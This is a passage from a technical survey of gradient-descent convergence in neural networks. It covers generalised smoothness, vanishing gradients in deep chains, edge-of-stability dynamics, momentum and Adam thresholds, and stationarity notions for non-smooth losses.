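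The product p still grows very slowly, which can delay other properties of the classifier. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU neurons and one input,

f(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0),

trained to give a negative output at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1. The best decision boundary is x = 0, as far as possible from both examples. They proved that from almost every starting point that classifies both examples correctly with loss below ½, gradient descent on the exponential loss e^(−yf(x)) moves the boundary to zero, but only at the rate 1/ln t.

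The boundary, (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), converges slowly because its numerator tends to a constant, usually nonzero, that depends on the initialisation, while its denominator grows like ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues estimate that with a standard random initialisation the numerator tends to at least 1 in about 10% of successful runs. With a numerator of 1, the boundary comes within 0.01 of zero only when the denominator reaches about 100, which takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰ steps, or more than 10⁴³.

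The gradient shrinks quickly in the same runs. Once each neuron responds to only one example, u = w₁ + b₁ follows the update u ← u + ηe^(−u), so u is about ln(ηt) and the gradient norm is about 1/(ηt). With η = 0.05, the norm falls to 0.01 after roughly 2,000 steps. The result is therefore compatible with a fast guarantee for ε-stationary points. It concerns the classifier's robustness to small input changes, which a small gradient does not ensure.

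### Curvature bounds that depend on the gradient or the loss

In examples like these, a single β is a poor description of a surface that flattens as training proceeds. Optimisation researchers have proposed bounds on the Hessian that vary with the gradient or the loss. The best known is (L₀, L₁)-smoothness:

‖∇²F(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖.

*Nesterov Finds GRAAL* (2025) recounts that Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which bounds the Hessian norm by L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖, after experiments in which the Hessian norm of deep networks correlated with the gradient norm. The function e^w has no global smoothness constant β but satisfies this condition with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1. The condition suggests a step size of order 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖), which keeps every update from being much longer than 1/L₁. This helps explain the common practice of gradient clipping, which shortens updates when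 the gradient is large.

But (L₀, L₁)-smoothness fails even for very small networks. At the point (t, 1/t), the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has zero gradient, while its curvature is about t² for large t. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) raises the gradient norm there to about λt, which still grows more slowly than the curvature. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) also shows that the condition fails for simple two-layer networks, even with weight decay or balanced layers.

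They use the loss in place of the gradient and call the condition (H₀, H₁)-smoothness:

‖∇²F(w)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(F(w) − min F).

The penalised two-weight example satisfies this condition, because the penalised loss at (t, 1/t) is about λt²/2, which grows as fast as the curvature. Without the penalty, the loss is zero everywhere on that curve, so no function of the loss can bound the curvature. The unpenalised example therefore also fails the more general condition in *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025), which allows any increasing function of the loss and includes (L₀, L₁)-smoothness as a special case.

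Where (H₀, H₁)-smoothness does hold, it restores the ordinary guarantee even if the starting sublevel set is unbounded. Curvature in that set is at most β = H₀ + H₁Δ, so the segment argument applies and gradient descent needs at most 2βΔ/ε² steps. The condition also favours longer steps as the loss falls, which Alimisis and colleagues offer as a reason for warm-up, gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training.

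They estimated the curvature of language models with 70 to 410 million parameters from changes in the minibatch gradient. Early in training, the curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss. In their 70-million-parameter model, this phase accounted for about 20% of the total reduction in loss. The curvature then rose while the loss continued to fall. A large enough H₀ could make the bound hold in the later phase too, but the bound would then be little better than a constant β.

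A stronger condition, with H₀ = 0, sometimes holds for separable data, which some classifier of a given kind labels without error. In *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness*, Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad (2026) prove this condition for certain two-layer networks with the exponential loss, and also prove that the gradient norm is at least μF(w) for some μ > 0. A step of size η then lowers the loss by an amount of order ημ²F². As in logistic regression, reaching a loss of δ therefore takes order 1/δ steps with a constant step size, but only order ln(1/δ) steps with a step size that grows like 1/F. Vaswani and colleagues prove this faster rate for full-gradient versions of RMSProp and Adam, two methods that rescale each coordinate of the update. They also prove that gradient descent, with or without heavy-ball momentum, is slower on the logistic loss with a single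 weight.

These theorems require fixed output weights, linearly separable data, and an activation whose slope stays above some positive number, which excludes ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. *Convergence Analysis of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Descent under Relaxed Assumptions* (2026) combines the gradient and loss conditions into a single condition with three constants, and its neural-network example also requires an activation with slope bounded away from zero.

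| Upper bound on the Hessian norm | Networks with a proof |
|---|---|
| H₁F | Two layers, fixed output weights, activation slope bounded away from zero, exponential loss |
| H₀ + H₁(F − min F) | Deep linear networks while exactly balanced; two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer with weight decay |
| Polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in ‖w‖, times 1 + √F | Any width and depth with smooth activations |

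The balanced case also applies less widely than it seems to, because gradient descent with finite steps drifts slightly away from exact balance. Only Mu and Klabjan's polynomial bound covers ordinary deep networks without restricting the weights, but it is the weakest of the three.

### Deep chains and vanishing gradients

Small weights cause the opposite difficulty: the gradient vanishes. Sun illustrates it with the chain ½(w₁w₂⋯w_D − 1)². The partial derivative for each weight contains the product of the other D − 1 weights. If every weight is 2, this product is 2^(D−1), and if every weight is ½ it is 2^(−(D−1)). For a start with all weights at ½, the last column below gives the approximate time that gradient flow needs to bring them close to 1, which is about 2^(D−2)/(D − 2):

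| Depth D | Starting loss | Starting gradient norm | Time to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.000009 | 15,000 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.00000001 | 10 million |

With ten layers and ε = 0.01, the starting point is already ε-stationary, so gradient descent meets the guarantee after zero steps, even though the loss is almost as high as that of a network that always outputs zero. With 30 layers, ε would have to be below 10⁻⁸ to exclude the starting point, which makes 1/ε² greater than 10¹⁶. The bound remains polynomial in 1/ε, but a useful ε has to be exponentially small in the depth.

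Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that this problem also occurs with random starts. The theorem covers chains with loss f(w₁w₂⋯w_D), where f is a fixed function whose value at p = 0 is well above its minimum, such as (p + 1)². The weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, as standard Xavier initialisation prescribes for layers with one neuron. With probability exponentially close to 1, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in D to bring the loss within a fixed constant of its minimum. This holds even for step sizes as large as e^(cD), for some constant c.

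The average absolute value of a standard normal weight is about 0.8, so the expected size of a product of 49 of them is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.00002. A gradient that starts small might grow after a few steps, so Shamir shows that it stays small throughout a neighbourhood of the starting point. If no weight is smaller than δ in absolute value, moving the weights by a distance of δ ln 2/√(D − 1) can at most double the product of any D − 1 of them. With high probability, δ is large enough compared with the gradient that gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to travel that far.

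Starting every weight near 1 avoids the small initial gradient, but training can still be slow. If the target is −1, the product p of the weights must change sign. All the weights shrink together at first, and when they reach ¾ in a chain of 30 layers, the gradient norm of ½(p + 1)² is about 0.001 and the loss is about ½. Progress remains slow until one weight crosses zero, after which the others grow again and the loss falls. Shamir proved that this process also takes exponentially many steps, for any step size below a constant. For squared loss and a negative target, a nearly matching upper bound shows that time exponential in D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, is enough if the starting weights differ enough in absolute value.

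These are lower bounds on the time to reach a low loss. They do not show whether the exponent in Mu and Klabjan's bound is necessary, because gradient descent on these chains finds ε-stationary points early for any moderate ε.

Wider layers may offer a way round the flat region. A single number cannot change sign without passing through zero, but a matrix can change continuously from one value to another without becoming the zero matrix on the way. To see whether gradient descent takes such a route, Shamir trained linear networks of 2 to 8 layers, each a 25 × 25 matrix, to represent minus the identity. Each setting had 50 runs, which stopped when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. The results depended on the starting point:

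| Start | Steps needed as depth grows |
|---|---|
| Xavier: random entries with variance 1/25 | Apparently exponential |
| Identity plus noise of variance 1/(25D)² | Apparently exponential |
| Identity plus noise of variance 1/(25D) | No exponential growth seen |

Exponential convergence times were not particularly common with other objectives. Shamir concludes that a polynomial-time theorem for deep linear networks must exclude either targets like this one or some plausible starting points, and that it is unclear how to do so with existing analyses.

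In practice, careful initialisation prevents much of the vanishing. Sun explains that giving each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its neuron keeps the average signal strength constant from layer to layer in a linear network, and that ReLU networks need twice that variance. But signal strength can still fluctuate around this average. In ReLU networks with all layers of width m, the expected variance of signal strength across layers grows roughly like e^(D/m), so a network that is deep relative to its width can still start badly. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every signal, remove these fluctuations in linear networks. Lechao Xiao and colleagues used a version of this idea for convolutional layers to train a 10,000-layer image classifier without normalisation layers or skip connections.

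## Training with steps too large for the guarantee

The step sizes that guarantee a falling loss are often far smaller than those that train networks well. At practical step sizes, the curvature tends to rise during training until η is at least 2/β, even when β bounds only the curvature along the path. Gradient descent usually keeps lowering the loss, though not at every step. Existing theories of this behaviour give no iteration count for real networks.

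### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full gradients and tracked the sharpness. Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared error and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose for the rest of training but never reached 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

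With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, a little further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. On a quadratic, where 2/η is the exact limit of stability, the oscillations would have grown forever. Here the loss soon started falling again, with frequent small rises, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at iteration 6,000, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

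The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activations, each trained separately with squared error and cross-entropy. It also appeared in a Transformer trained on WikiText-2, in deep linear networks trained on Gaussian data, and in a ResNet and two VGG networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The sharpness rises much less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy data, so a safe step size can be practical in those cases. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, as the predictions become confident and the loss flattens.

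### What happens to the iteration count

The bound of 2βΔ/ε² steps comes from summing the guaranteed decrease in loss at each step, η(1 − βη/2)‖∇F(w)‖². At the edge of stability, any valid smoothness constant β is at least about 2/η, so 1 − βη/2 is at most about zero and the loss may rise. The induction that keeps the weights in the starting sublevel set then fails too, because it relies on the loss never rising.

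Using a smaller step restores the guarantee but makes training much longer. For a VGG network with batch normalisation, Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow numerically and found that the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 by the time training accuracy reached 99%. Stable training would require a step size below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and therefore at least 16,622 steps. The usual step size of 1/β would require about 33,000 steps. With η = 0.16, training took only 329.

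Adjusting the step to the current curvature does not help much. Cohen and colleagues also set η to one over the current sharpness at each iteration, which made the loss fall every time. This rule did clearly worse than a fixed step of one over the initial sharpness, even though the fixed step often raised the loss. The line-search experiments in *Stepping on the Edge* had a similar result.

### Why the curvature averages 2/η

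Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, uses the same summation as the iteration count, but with the actual curvature in place of the bound β. Let rₜ be the average curvature along the step from wₜ to wₜ₊₁, with more weight near the start of the step. Taylor's theorem then gives the change in loss exactly:

F(wₜ₊₁) = F(wₜ) − η(1 − ηrₜ/2)‖∇F(wₜ)‖².

The loss falls if rₜ is below 2/η and rises if it is above. Adding up T steps gives

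Σ(2/η − rₜ)‖∇F(wₜ)‖² = 2(F(w₀) − F(w_T))/η² ≤ 2Δ/η².

Suppose all T gradients have norm above ε. Then the average of rₜ, weighted by the squared gradient norms, is at least

2/η − 2Δ/(η²ε²T).

Gradient descent with a large step size η either reaches a small gradient or keeps encountering curvature close to the threshold 2/η. For example, suppose η = 0.01, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the threshold is 200. If gradient descent has not found an ε-stationary point after a million steps, the average curvature along its steps was at least 198. If the gradients never become small and the loss stays bounded, this average tends to 2/η.

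This result holds for any twice continuously differentiable loss with a lower bound. In Litman's experiments, with four step sizes and 4,000 steps each, the weighted average approached 2/η. But the result does not require the average to approach 2/η in a run that converges quickly. For example, gradient descent on ½βw² with η = 1/β reaches the minimum in one step, and the curvature is β, half the critical value. The theorem also does not explain why networks reach the edge of stability so early, which depends on progressive sharpening.

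Progressive sharpening has no general explanation. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, looked for its source by training the same small tanh network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, in batches of 4,096 images and over a wide range of step sizes. After they rescaled the step sizes to allow for momentum, the sharpness curves for different optimisers almost coincided until each run came near its own edge of stability. This suggests that the network and the data cause the sharpening, and that the optimiser determines where it stops. However, the sharpness fell at first, and at small step sizes it was still below its initial value after 200,000 steps.

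### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the swings do not grow for ever. Let S be the sharpness at a reference point w̄, let u be the corresponding unit eigenvector, and suppose the weights are at a distance x from w̄ along u. A cubic expansion of the loss gives the gradient there:

∇F(w̄ + xu) = ∇F(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄) + …

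The term xSu produces the oscillation, because each gradient step overshoots w̄ by more than the last when S is above 2/η. The next term comes from the third derivatives of F. It is proportional to x² times the gradient of the sharpness, because that gradient equals the gradient of uᵀ∇²F(w̄)u. The factor x² has the same sign on both sides of w̄, so the term does not cancel as the weights oscillate. Each gradient step therefore also moves the weights in the direction in which the sharpness falls fastest.

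Let y = S − 2/η be the excess sharpness. Let a = −∇F·∇S, which measures how fast ordinary gradient steps raise the sharpness, and let b = ‖∇S‖². In the simplest case, each step changes x and y as follows:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(a − ½bx²).

At first x is tiny and the sharpness rises by ηa per step. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, y is positive and the oscillation in x grows exponentially. The sharpness stops rising when ½bx² = a, which happens at |x| = √(2a/b), and it falls when |x| is larger than this. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

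For small steps, these equations reduce to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which a certain combination of x and y never changes. That makes it easy to calculate a whole cycle. The table uses η = 0.01, a = 4 and b = 80,000, and starts with an oscillation of 1% of the balanced size:

| Point in the cycle | Oscillation \|x\| | Sharpness | Extra loss x²/η | Gradient along u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
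| Sharpness crosses 2/η | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| Sharpness peaks | 0.01 | 205.7 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| Oscillation peaks | 0.034 | 200 | 0.12 | 6.8 |
| Sharpness is lowest | 0.01 | 194.3 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| Cycle ends | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

The last column shows that the gradient norm now mostly measures the oscillation, which is a further problem for the guarantee. In this example, a gradient of norm 0.014 at w̄ is enough to keep the cycle going, yet the norm at the iterates is often above 2. In Damian and colleagues' experiments, the oscillation settled at its balanced size after a few cycles. If it did so here, the gradient norm would stay near 2 until a or b changed.

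Damian and colleagues compared gradient descent with a constrained path. After each step, this path returns to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along u. The loss falls at every step of the constrained path. They proved that the iterates of gradient descent stay close to this path plus the predicted oscillation, and their predictions matched the behaviour of small fully connected, convolutional and Transformer networks.

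The theorem assumes progressive sharpening, only one eigenvalue near the threshold, and limits on the third and fourth derivatives. It covers on the order of 1/(η√a) steps, which in the example is 50, up to a constant factor, whereas a full cycle takes more than 300. Damian and colleagues say the result is too local to prove convergence to a stationary point, even of the constrained problem, so it gives no iteration count.

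### When there is no flat stationary point nearby

In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) ask why gradient descent enters this regime. They prove, under a mild technical condition, that from almost every starting point it cannot converge to a stationary point with sharpness above 2/η. If every stationary point near its path is that sharp, gradient descent has no nearby point to converge to.

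They argue that networks with normalisation layers may well have no flat stationary points nearby. Such a layer makes the output independent of the scale of some of the weights, ζ. Rescaling ζ therefore does not change the data loss, so the gradient of the data loss with respect to ζ is perpendicular to ζ. A weight-decay penalty λ‖w‖² contributes the gradient 2λζ, which is parallel to ζ. Perpendicular gradients cannot cancel, so the penalised loss has no stationary point with ζ ≠ 0.

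In practice, programmers add a small constant to the normalisation's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Stationary points can then exist, but only where the signal entering the layer is about as small as that constant. Their sharpness is of the order of one over the constant.

This argument rules out exact stationary points but not approximate ones. The gradient of the penalised loss has a component of 2λ‖ζ‖ along ζ, so when λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.01, the argument does not rule out ε-stationary points wherever ‖ζ‖ is at most 10. The argument also does not apply to networks without normalisation or weight decay. Cohen and colleagues found such networks at the edge of stability too, and Ahn and colleagues rely on the measured rise in sharpness for them.

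One proposed explanation for why training does not diverge is that the iterates stay in a forward-invariant region, meaning one that no gradient step leaves. For example, gradient descent diverges on the quadratic 20θ₁² + θ₂² with a step size of 2/39, which is slightly too large. If the loss is tanh(20θ₁² + θ₂²) instead, the curvature at the minimum is the same, but the surface flattens farther out and the iterates stay near the minimum.

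A one-neuron network with loss (θ₁ tanh θ₂)² behaves similarly. Ahn and colleagues started gradient descent at (θ₁, θ₂) = (13, 0.01) with a step size of 2/150. The nearest minimum, (13, 0), has a sharpness of 338, more than twice the threshold of 150. Gradient descent bounced along the valley of minima until the sharpness fell to about 150, near θ₁ = 8.7. When they removed the tanh, gradient descent diverged.

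In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks with tanh or ReLU activations converged at a step size of 2/30, while a linear network diverged. But training with large steps does not always require a flattening activation, because Cohen and colleagues trained deep linear networks at the edge of stability.

### Central flows and Edge Flow

Since the individual swings are hard to analyse, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, model their average. Over many swings the term xSu averages to zero, but ½x²∇S does not. The smoothed path therefore follows

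dw/dt = −η[∇F(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the mean square of x and one unit of time corresponds to one step. At the edge of stability, they choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at exactly 2/η, which gives σ² = 2a/b, the square of the balanced size. The effect is to remove from ∇F its component along ∇S, so the flow lowers the loss as steeply as it can without changing the sharpness. They call this a central flow, and its general form allows any number of eigenvalues at the threshold.

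A short calculation shows what kind of iteration count might replace the old one. Let g be the part of the gradient that remains after the projection, or the whole gradient while the sharpness is below 2/η. With at most one eigenvalue at the threshold, the loss along the flow falls at the rate η‖g‖². So ‖g‖ is at most ε at some time before

Δ/(ηε²).

This count is the same as the earlier one for very small steps, but it doesn't require η to be below 2/β. It applies to the flow, not to gradient descent itself. A small g means only that the loss cannot fall much without a change in sharpness, so ∇F may still be large.

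The derivation of the central flow is informal. It assumes the oscillation is much faster than every other change, and no theorem bounds the distance between the central flow and gradient descent on a real network. The evidence that the two stay close comes from experiments. In one, a Vision Transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01 reached the sharpness threshold of 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent throughout, while gradient flow drifted away.

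A central flow leaves out the overshoot when the sharpness first crosses 2/η. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, includes it by following three quantities: the centre w̄ of the swings, their direction u and their size x. The centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of a swing,

dw̄/dt = −½[∇F(w̄ + xu) + ∇F(w̄ − xu)],

while u turns towards the top eigenvector and x changes at the rate (S(w̄) − 2/η)x. One gradient step corresponds to a time η in these equations. Nothing in them fixes the sharpness at 2/η. It settles there through the same feedback that Damian and colleagues found.

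At its coarsest setting, Edge Flow simulates one gradient step with two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, about three times as much computation as the step itself. In Marion's experiments, it followed gradient descent at least as closely as earlier flows did and reproduced the first spikes in the loss. According to the model, a larger initial oscillation should reduce these spikes because the sharpness starts to fall sooner. In the example in the table, starting at 10% of the balanced size instead of 1% would reduce the extra loss at the peak from 0.12 to about 0.065.

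Edge Flow assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives and that the iterates oscillate quickly along one direction around a slowly moving centre. The derivation drops higher-order corrections and does not apply to quadratics. Marion does not establish exactly when the derivation is valid or derive an iteration count.

### A convergence proof for products of two weights

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves that gradient descent converges at the edge of stability for losses of the form l(xy), where x and y are single weights. The loss l must have five continuous derivatives and a minimum at some finite z* with l″(z*) > 0. The main condition is that

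α = 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″

is positive at z*. Gan calls this number the product-stability of l.

Suppose gradient descent runs directly on l(z) with a step size slightly above 2/l″(z*). The minimum is unstable, but if α is positive and the start is close enough, the iterates settle into a cycle between two points, one on each side of the minimum. Litman's analysis of such cycles contains a coefficient whose sign determines whether they appear above or below the critical step size. For a single weight, that coefficient is −α/(6l″), so the two papers derive the same condition in different ways.

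With two weights, the product z = xy changes as if gradient descent were acting on l with step size η(x² + y²). The iterates first approach the alternating cycle. While z alternates, each step multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by 1 − η²l′(z)², as in the earlier two-weight network. This slowly reduces x² + y², which lowers the sharpness. When the sharpness falls just below 2/η, the cycle disappears and the weights converge to a minimum.

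If the initial sharpness is far enough above the threshold for the weights to go through all these phases, the final sharpness is about

2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α.

Binary cross-entropy satisfies the condition whenever its minimum is finite, for example when the same input appears equally often with each label. In that case l″ = 1/4 and α = 1/32, so for η = 0.1 the final sharpness is about 19.96, just below the threshold of 20. The theorem does not cover the squared loss ½(z − 1)², which has α = 0, but other authors have proved convergence for it separately.

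Gan's theorem is rigorous, but it applies only when the weights start near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η and η is below an unspecified limit. Each pair of steps changes x² + y² by a fraction of order η², so the slow phase takes at least on the order of 1/η² steps if the initial sharpness exceeds 2/η by a fixed percentage. That estimate applies to two weights and does not extend to a real network.

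### Minibatches, momentum and Adam

With minibatches the sharpness usually stays below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding noise to the equations for x and y. The noise keeps the oscillation going even when the sharpness is below the threshold, and the oscillation in turn keeps lowering the sharpness. The result is a gap of

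ηbv/(4a)

below 2/η, where v is the variance of the gradient noise along u. With the values from the table and v = 0.1, the sharpness settles at about 195. Halving the batch size roughly doubles v and moves it to about 190. Measurements on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets agreed with the formula. The proof makes most of the same assumptions as the theorem of Damian and colleagues and covers a similarly short time.

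In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) derive the threshold from the spread of the weights over many training runs. Along a direction with curvature h, a full-gradient step multiplies the variance of the weights by (1 − ηh)², which exceeds 1 exactly when h is above 2/η. If h varies from batch to batch, the average of (1 − ηh)² is larger, so the spread starts growing at a lower average curvature. For η = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 50 in h across batches, the threshold falls from 200 to about 187. Their equations assume the weights are roughly Gaussian and become inaccurate when they are not.

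A different measure of curvature does reach 2/η with minibatches. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed this measure, Batch Sharpness, in 2024. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches.

Momentum, which adds a fraction γ of the previous update to the current one, changes the threshold. With full gradients, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness levels off at the value that theory predicts for quadratics. With small batches, however, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that momentum has the opposite effect:

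| Method | Measure of curvature | Levels off near | For η = 0.01, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients, no momentum | Sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Full gradients, heavy-ball momentum | Sharpness | 2(1 + γ)/η | 380 |
| Full gradients, Nesterov momentum | Sharpness | 2(1 + γ)/((1 + 2γ)η) | 136 |
| Minibatches, no momentum | Batch Sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Small batches, either kind of momentum | Batch Sharpness | 2(1 − γ)/η | 20 |

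With small batches, momentum acts like a larger step size, η/(1 − γ), which is ten times η for γ = 0.9. For 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batches of at most 16 counted as small, and larger batches gave values in between. When Andreyev and colleagues suddenly raised the step size during training, the loss spiked and the curvature then settled at a new, lower level, as expected near a limit of stability. Their experiments used fairly simple image classifiers with squared error, and they have not proved that Batch Sharpness determines stability with momentum.

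Adam also divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size. Cohen, Damian and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found an adaptive edge of stability for Adam, where the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − γ before adding it to the average, so the heavy-ball formula becomes 2(1 + γ)/((1 − γ)η), or 38/η for the usual γ = 0.9. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, the central flow shows that the oscillation also moves the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where the method can take longer steps.

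### Sharpness in language-model training

Computing the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a model with billions of parameters takes too much computation to do routinely, so researchers use measures that require less. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces critical sharpness, which takes fewer than ten forward passes once the update direction is known. By this measure, OLMo-2 language models with up to 7 billion parameters showed both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability, during pre-training and the mid-training stage that follows. Critical sharpness depends on the update direction, so it can differ from the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

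Researchers can check such substitutes directly at a much smaller scale. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness from the effect of perturbing the weights. In Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million parameters, this estimate closely followed the true top eigenvalue throughout pre-training.

Other optimisers need other definitions. Muon, for example, updates whole weight matrices and controls the spectral norm of each update. For models with 130 million parameters, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) therefore measures the largest curvature over all updates whose matrices have spectral norm at most 1, and divides it by the size of the gradient. The search may stop below this maximum, so the true curvature could be higher than measured.

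## Non-smooth activations and minibatch gradients

The step-size rules so far assume that the loss has a Hessian and that every step uses the full gradient. With ReLU activations, the loss has no Hessian at some weights, and practitioners nearly always estimate the gradient from a minibatch. Corners in the loss can make ε-stationary points impossible to find, and minibatch noise raises the iteration count from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε⁴.

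### Corners in the loss

The slope of the ReLU activation jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Take a single ReLU neuron with one weight w and two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with label −1. With half the squared error as the loss on each example,

F(w) = ¼(|w| + 1)² + ¼.

The minimum is at w = 0, where the slope jumps from −½ to ½. The second derivative does not exist there, and no finite β holds on any interval around it. At every other w the slope is larger than ½ in absolute value. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 eventually alternates between about 0.026 and −0.026. The loss stays within 0.013 of its minimum, but the gradient norm stays at about 0.51 forever.

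The set of weights at which a ReLU network has a corner usually has zero volume, so gradient descent rarely lands on a corner. Steps that cross a corner cause the difficulty, because the gradient before the step does not indicate the slope on the other side.

### Clarke and Goldstein stationarity

Clarke's generalised gradient extends the gradient to points where a function has a corner, such as zero for |x|. It is the set of all limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching the given point, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at zero, the limits are −1 and 1, so the set is the interval from −1 to 1. A point is ε-Clarke-stationary if its set contains a vector of norm at most ε. Zero meets this condition because its set contains 0. When ε is below 1, no other point does, since even at x = 10⁻⁹ the set contains only the ordinary gradient, 1.

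Under Goldstein's 1977 definition, a point is (δ, ε)-stationary if some weighted average of the generalised gradients at points within distance δ of it has norm at most ε. For |x|, every point within δ of zero is stationary in this sense, because its neighbourhood includes both slopes, −1 and 1, which average to zero. In the ReLU example, both points of the cycle meet the definition for δ = 0.03.

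For a loss with smoothness constant β, the two definitions are almost interchangeable. If δ = ε/(3β), all gradients within distance δ of the centre differ from the gradient there by at most ε/3. If a weighted average of these gradients has norm ε/3, the gradient at the centre therefore has norm below ε.

For larger δ, a Goldstein point need not be near a stationary point. The gradient of F(x, y) = eˣ cos y is (1, 0) at the origin and (−1, 0) at (0, π). These average to zero, so the origin is (π, 0)-stationary. But the gradient norm is eˣ everywhere, so F has no stationary point.

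### What no algorithm can guarantee

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions*, considered functions whose value changes by at most G times the distance moved. They proved that for any ε below 1 and any algorithm limited to a finite number of queries, there is such a function on which the algorithm finds an ε-Clarke-stationary point with probability at most ½, even if every query returns both the value and a generalised gradient.

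The proof uses functions like a zigzag line, which is steep everywhere except at its corners. After finitely many queries, two zigzags can agree at every queried point and still have their corners in different places, so an algorithm that cannot tell them apart must miss the corners of at least one of them half the time. A smoothness constant prevents this. In the one-dimensional lower bound for smooth functions, the function could rise only in gaps between queries longer than 4ε, whereas a function with corners can rise in any gap.

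It might seem enough to get close to an ε-stationary point, as gradient descent does on |x|. Kornowski and Shamir (2021), in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that this also fails in the worst case. For fixed constants c and C and any algorithm, they constructed a function of n variables on which the first T queries all stay at least a distance c from every c-stationary point, with probability at least

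1 − CT·e^(−cn).

The constructed function looks like a funnel almost everywhere. A narrow channel leads from the bottom of the funnel, in a hidden direction, to a flat region that contains all the c-stationary points. In high dimension the channel fills a tiny share of the space, and an algorithm that never enters it learns nothing about its direction, so the number of queries must be exponential in n.

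### Finding Goldstein points

Goldstein points are much easier to find. Zhang and colleagues gave a randomised method that needs on the order of

ΔG²/(δε³)

queries, up to logarithms, whatever the number of variables. It keeps a vector m, initially the gradient at the current point, and works as follows:

1. Try a step of length δ in the direction −m. If the loss falls by at least δ‖m‖/4, accept the step and start again from the new point.
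2. Otherwise, pick a random point on the segment just tried, compute the gradient there and replace m by a weighted average of m and this gradient.
3. Stop when ‖m‖ is at most ε.

If the loss did not fall enough, the slopes along the segment were on average much smaller than the slope predicted from m, so mixing one of them into m tends to shorten it. On |x| with x = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, the trial step lands at −0.005 and leaves the loss unchanged. A random point on the segment has slope −1 with probability ½, and averaging that slope with the original slope of 1 gives zero. Each accepted step lowers the loss by at least δε/4, so there are at most 4Δ/(δε) accepted steps, and each search takes about G²/ε² trials. For Δ = G = 1 and δ = ε = 0.01, the total is about 10⁸ trials, ignoring constants.

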